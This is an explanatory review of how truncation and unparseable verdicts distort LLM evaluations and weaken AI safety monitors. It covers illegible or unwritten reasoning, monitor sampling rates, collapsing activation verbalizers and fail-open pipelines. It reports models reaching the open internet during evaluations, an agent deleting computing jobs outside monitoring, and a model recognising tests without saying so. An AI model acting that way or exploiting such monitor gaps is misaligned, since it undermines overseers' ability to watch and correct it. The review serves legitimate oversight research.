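Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) show in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* how much a token cap can change a score. They gave two small Qwen3.5 models the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME and sampled 64 attempts at each. With a cap of 16,384 tokens, 84% to 90% of the attempts hit the cap, and the models' average scores were 10.5% and 16.2%. With a cap of 65,536 tokens, 9% to 18% hit it, and the scores rose to 75.4% and 84.5%. At the lower cap, the scores were almost equal to the shares of attempts that finished, so nearly every finished attempt must have been right, and the test mostly measured how often the models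 finished.

A cap can also reverse a comparison. With reasoning off, the models solved 91.7% of the English math problems and 88.3% of the same problems in Turkish at least once in 64 attempts. With reasoning on and the same cap, they solved 40.0% in English and 85.0% in Turkish, which on its own would suggest that they were far better at mathematics in Turkish. Their English attempts had become much longer, and 86.7% of them reached the cap, compared with 39.9% in Turkish.

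SecEval, a cybersecurity benchmark, caps answers at five tokens, which is enough for a multiple-choice letter. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes running it on GPT-5.4 through a Microsoft service that accepts no cap below 16. The service rejected all 2,189 requests, so the model never answered. SecEval's software stored the error messages as answers, searched them for the letters A to D, and reported an accuracy of 0.3%. With a cap of 16 tokens, the accuracy was 81.4%.

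*The Coupling Tax* (2026) separates the accuracy of finished answers from that of truncated ones. If a share *ρ* of the answers reach the cap, then:

score = (1 − ρ) × accuracy of finished answers + ρ × accuracy of truncated answers

With a cap of 512 tokens on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 99.0% of finished answers were right, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. At those rates, the score would be 72% if 40% of answers were truncated. Truncated answers scored above zero because the software searched them for partial results. At a cap of 128 tokens, almost no truncated answers contained a result.

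The gap between 99.0% and 31.8% overstates the effect of truncation, because harder problems need longer answers and the model would have got some of them wrong anyway. For the same reason, scoring only the finished answers makes a model look too good. In *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026), raising a Qwen3.6 model's cap from 20,000 to 100,000 tokens greatly reduced the number of invalid outputs in the main test and raised overall accuracy, while accuracy among valid outputs stayed about the same. According to the paper, though, the valid outputs at each cap may come from different inputs.

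### When a higher cap changes little

The simplest test is to raise the token cap until the score stops changing. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and harmed none. In a second experiment with 1,319 questions, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved none and harmed one. The average answer grew by only 2.9 tokens, so the higher cap added almost no compute.

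Truncation doesn't always affect a study's conclusion. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used a model's failures to label some problems as hard. Raising the cap on response length reduced truncated responses from 9.6% to 3.2%, but the set of hard problems changed no more than it did between two runs at the same cap. *CleanScore* (2026) compared models' scores on public benchmark questions and on fresh versions of them. Three small models had 11% to 25% of their answers truncated. Leaving out the affected questions changed one model's estimated advantage on public questions from 1.5 points to −0.8, but a rerun with more space for answers supported the original finding of no clear gap between public and fresh questions.

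A program can also fail to find an answer in a response that finished normally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a search for a fixed answer pattern found nothing in 66% to 99% of responses from EuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter model, depending on the benchmark. On a set of hard science questions, the search failed on 21.2% of responses from the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model but only 4.9% from the 8-billion-parameter version. If the program marked these responses wrong, the larger model would lose more points for its formatting than the smaller one.

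### Verdicts that no program can parse

Many answers can't be checked against an answer key, so evaluators ask a judge model for a verdict, which software then has to extract from the judge's reply.

The share of replies without a usable verdict varies widely. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), it was below 3% for all seven judges, and more than half of those failures were scores written in words or replies that reached the cap before giving a score. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), only about 76% of one judge's free-text verdicts could be parsed. Taşaltı and colleagues found the highest rates when a Gemma 4 model judged long solutions from Qwen3.5 models. The Gemma judge reached its own cap of 16,384 tokens on 33% to 54% of judgments, and it rarely gave a verdict in those cases.

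These failures are unevenly spread. The judge in *Pinned and Still Unstable* rated each item ten times, and most items kept at least nine valid verdicts. Only 76% of verdicts were valid on average, so the other items must have lost nearly 40% or more of theirs. The researchers could not identify what those items had in common. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) found that failures depended on language and prompt. One large Qwen3 model almost always wrote parseable verdicts, but failed often when the prompt asked it to reason step by step in Greek.

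Constrained decoding prevents most format errors. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, at least 99.8% of verdicts produced with it were valid. But a valid reply may contain no judgment. In the study of non-English developer support, some judges returned empty JSON objects, which a parser accepts. A schema that requires a label prevents this, but it can make a judge output a label without having reached a conclusion.

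A parser can also record a verdict that the judge did not give. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a first run in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model seemed to answer every question in a trivia test correctly. The software had searched the judge's replies for "CORRECT", which is also part of "INCORRECT". The researchers noticed because the judge had apparently given 190 verdicts of "CORRECT" and none of "INCORRECT", which was implausible for such a small model. An error that affected only a tenth of the verdicts would have been much harder to notice.

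*SLMJury* (2026) tests for "incorrect" properly, but its parser could still mistake an unfinished reply for a verdict. The parser tries six patterns in turn, and the sixth accepts whichever of "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the reply. If the cap cuts a judge off after "I still need to check whether step two is correct", the parser could record an approval, and the count of replies without a verdict would then be too low.

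### How a missing verdict changes the score

Evaluation tools do not agree on how to count a missing verdict. Suppose a judge approves 720 of 1,000 answers, rejects 180 and gives no usable verdict on the other 100:

| Treatment of missing verdicts | Where it appears | Score in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | *Inside the Unfair Judge* and *JudgeSense* (2026), a test of how prompt wording affects judges | 80% |
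| Count them as failures | *SLMJury*, which keeps them out of the correct total | 72% |
| Count them as approvals | Taşaltı and colleagues, as a test of how much the missing verdicts matter | 82% |

Leaving out failed outputs is fair only if they resemble the rest. *Inside the Unfair Judge* checked this by comparing the causes of failure on original and altered inputs, and found differences of at most one percentage point. *JudgeSense* records malformed replies separately from refusals and never assigns them the nearest label. When some judges refuse items, it compares judges only on the items that every judge rated.

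The way an evaluation counts unfinished judgments can change its scores. Taşaltı and colleagues examined a metric that counts a correct answer only if a judge also approves the reasoning in most of three judgments. A judgment that reaches its token cap without a verdict counts as neither an approval nor a rejection, so an answer can fail without being rejected once. On the same solutions, the extra requirement lowered scores by 5.7 points with a Gemma 4 judge and by 1.4 points with a Qwen3.6 judge. Counting Gemma's unfinished judgments as approvals removed 93% of the 5.7-point drop. That figure is an upper limit because some of those judgments would have ended in rejection, but the token cap may still account for most of the apparent flaws in reasoning.

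Judges can also miss damage in the text they grade. The researchers deleted the last quarter of the reasoning from 720 correct solutions and put the final answer back. Three judges had accepted 90% to 98% of the intact solutions, and their acceptance rates fell by only 3 to 8 percentage points. The deletion left a visible gap, so a less obvious cut might have lowered the rates less.

### Reasoning that a monitor cannot read

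A monitor that flags suspicious reasoning or actions depends on text that the agent did not write for it. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied 14 reasoning models and found that many wrote reasoning that neither people nor monitoring models could follow, then gave a clear final answer. Claude models were the exception. When Jose forced a model to answer from the legible parts alone, its accuracy fell by 53%, so the illegible parts seemed to matter. But when models tried the same question repeatedly, the more legible attempts were not more accurate.

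Jose also found that reasoning became less legible on harder questions, so a monitor that skips illegible text would skip difficult tasks more often than easy ones. Having the monitor judge illegible text anyway may be worse, because it can return a well-formed verdict that nothing is wrong with a passage it could not interpret.

Illegible reasoning is a different problem from unwritten reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A legibility check would not detect unwritten reasoning, because the text can be clear and still omit reasoning that mattered.

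A monitor can also miss problems when an agent's log is too long for it to read in full. If the log has 500,000 tokens and the monitor can read 200,000, software has to cut, split or summarize the log. If the software keeps only the end, and the agent spent its last 200,000 tokens in a loop, the monitor would read only the loop. Replacing repeated stretches with a short note before cutting the log would leave more room for the rest. Loop detectors inside agents could locate these stretches, but the pipeline should keep the original log in case the detector was wrong.

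### How much of the traffic a monitor reads

Even a monitor that never fails can only judge what it receives. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the shares that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives for the company's internal use of its models:

| Internal traffic | Share that a monitor reads | What the monitor sees |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning from common agent programs | All | Response only |
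| Responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | Response only |
| High-impact tool calls from common coding agents | 25% | Prompt and response |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | Prompt and response |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently | Prompt and response |

A second stage removes false alarms and sends about 50 runs a week to people. If the monitor independently samples 0.2% of requests, it has a 2% chance of reading at least one of ten related requests. On 31 August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had extended this monitoring to most of its other internal use of frontier agents, so the table may understate current coverage.

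The public figures may also make the monitoring look stronger than it is. METR, an organization that evaluates AI risks, reviewed the unredacted report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) write in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that examples withheld from the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

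Developers also search old logs after an incident. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. If one verdict in 10,000 were unusable, a search of that size would leave about 48,000 transcripts without a result.

Anthropic also monitors for misuse by having the model assess its own conversations. In the method described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), software adds a short instruction after each response, and the model then reports whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority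 ones, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

The method takes little computation because the server has already processed the conversation. But if the response ended in a loop, the model would write its assessment directly after hundreds of copies of the same phrase. Whisper's prompts carried loops from one window to the next in this way. The assessment could therefore plausibly loop too, though Zhang and colleagues do not report this.

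### Tools that turn internal activity into text

Some monitors use a model's activations instead of its written output. Activations are numbers, so activation verbalization uses a language model to describe them in words. That description is also model output and can be degenerate.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a tool made of two models trained together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Anthropic used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to recognize a test without saying so.

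*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) measured how often such descriptions break down. The researchers gave a model a text of at most 64 tokens, and a second model had to reconstruct the text from only the first model's activation at the last token. Another model then answered questions using only the reconstruction, and a judge scored the answers against the original. The researchers trained the reconstructing model first on original texts, then in several rounds of preference training that rewarded reconstructions that led to better answers.

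They tracked two kinds of collapse:

- Within-output collapse is repetition inside one reconstruction. They flagged an output if it had at least eight four-grams and a repetition score of at least 0.5.
- Cross-output collapse is the same reconstruction for different texts. They flagged every output that exactly matched another, ignoring capitals and spacing.

The table shows within-output collapse and the average score for answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, before preference training and at the round the researchers selected:

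| Source of activation | Model that reconstructs the text | Repetitive outputs | Answer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6% → 28.4% | 0.458 → 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 1.5% → 36.6% | 0.389 → 0.624 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Mistral-Small-24B | 0.3% → 55.5% | 0.473 → 0.587 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.5% → 30.3% | 0.411 → 0.638 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4% → 22.9% | 0.325 → 0.520 |

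Cross-output collapse stayed below 1% throughout. Zhao and colleagues consider it the more serious fault, because identical descriptions of different texts would mean the model was ignoring the activation. They tolerate some repetition if the information survives, and the higher scores support this on average. But repetition did lose information in one case, Llama on Wikipedia texts. Its score for specific details fell after preference training, and the 13.4% of outputs that had collapsed accounted for about 70% of the fall.

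The preferred examples did not teach the model to repeat itself, since the researchers had excluded collapsed outputs from them. In a smaller experiment, training only on the preferred examples left repetition at 0.6%, while training on the contrast between preferred and rejected examples raised it to 4.6%. Cardoso and colleagues, however, used preference training to reduce loops on scanned pages. The difference may be due to the reward, which in the first study depended mostly on whether another model could answer questions from the text. That model can still answer correctly when a phrase is repeated, so repetition does little to lower the reward.

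Both measures miss some bad outputs. An output needs at least 11 tokens to contain eight four-grams, so a shorter one cannot count as repetitive. Two vague descriptions that differ by one word do not count as identical. Neither measure detects invented details. In tests by Zhao and colleagues on one-sentence patient summaries, three earlier verbalizers gave a false name in 87% to 99% of cases. The new method gave a false name in only 10% of cases, but the right name in 3%.

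The researchers' own judge had a cap of eight tokens, and any reply without a readable score counted as zero. Scoring these replies as zero can make a method look worse than it is, but it can't hide a failure.

Lindsey writes that tools of this kind already form the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Failing open and failing closed

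When a check returns no usable verdict, a pipeline that fails open lets the item pass, and one that fails closed holds it back. Programmers can make a pipeline fail open by accident, for example by writing code that raises an alarm only if the verdict is "harmful". That code treats an empty, looped or truncated reply as safe.

In a hypothetical example, a monitor reads a million agent logs, 100 of which contain something dangerous, and 2% of its verdicts are unusable. If the pipeline fails open, 20,000 logs pass without review. If the failures are random, about two of the dangerous logs will be among them.

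But failures may cluster in long logs, which leave the monitor less room to answer and are more likely to contain loops. Suppose all 20,000 failures fall among the 100,000 longest logs, and 60 of the 100 dangerous logs are there too, because agents do more in long runs. The monitor then fails on a fifth of the long logs and about 12 dangerous ones pass, even though the overall rate of unusable verdicts is still 2%.

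Failing closed would catch those 12 if someone reviewed everything the pipeline held back. People at Anthropic review 50 logs a week, and at that rate 20,000 logs would take almost eight years. A pipeline that fails closed therefore needs an automatic second attempt, with a higher cap, a constrained format or a log split into shorter pieces. Repeating the request unchanged would often repeat the failure, as with Whisper. For an agent that is still running, the pipeline could hold back only actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting files, and let the rest continue.

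Degenerate outputs do well-documented harm to evaluations, where researchers have measured wrong scores and reversed comparisons. They could plausibly harm safety monitoring too, but the known gaps in monitoring had other causes. For example, ai.rud.is describes an agent at Anthropic that deleted a large number of computing jobs while running outside the monitoring system. The company learned of it from the deletion and had no monitoring record to show whether it was a mistake.

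Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports a check that failed open on a much larger scale. According to ai.rud.is, one setting had disabled the filters on contractors' conversations for almost a year and had also stopped the system from recording what the filters would have flagged. A later review of the stored conversations found no evidence of concerning misuse. No output was degenerate, but a monitor whose replies stopped parsing could also leave an empty list of alarms, which would look the same as a year with nothing to flag. If the system had stored every verdict, including "no problem found", the number of verdicts would have fallen 133 million short of the number of exchanges.
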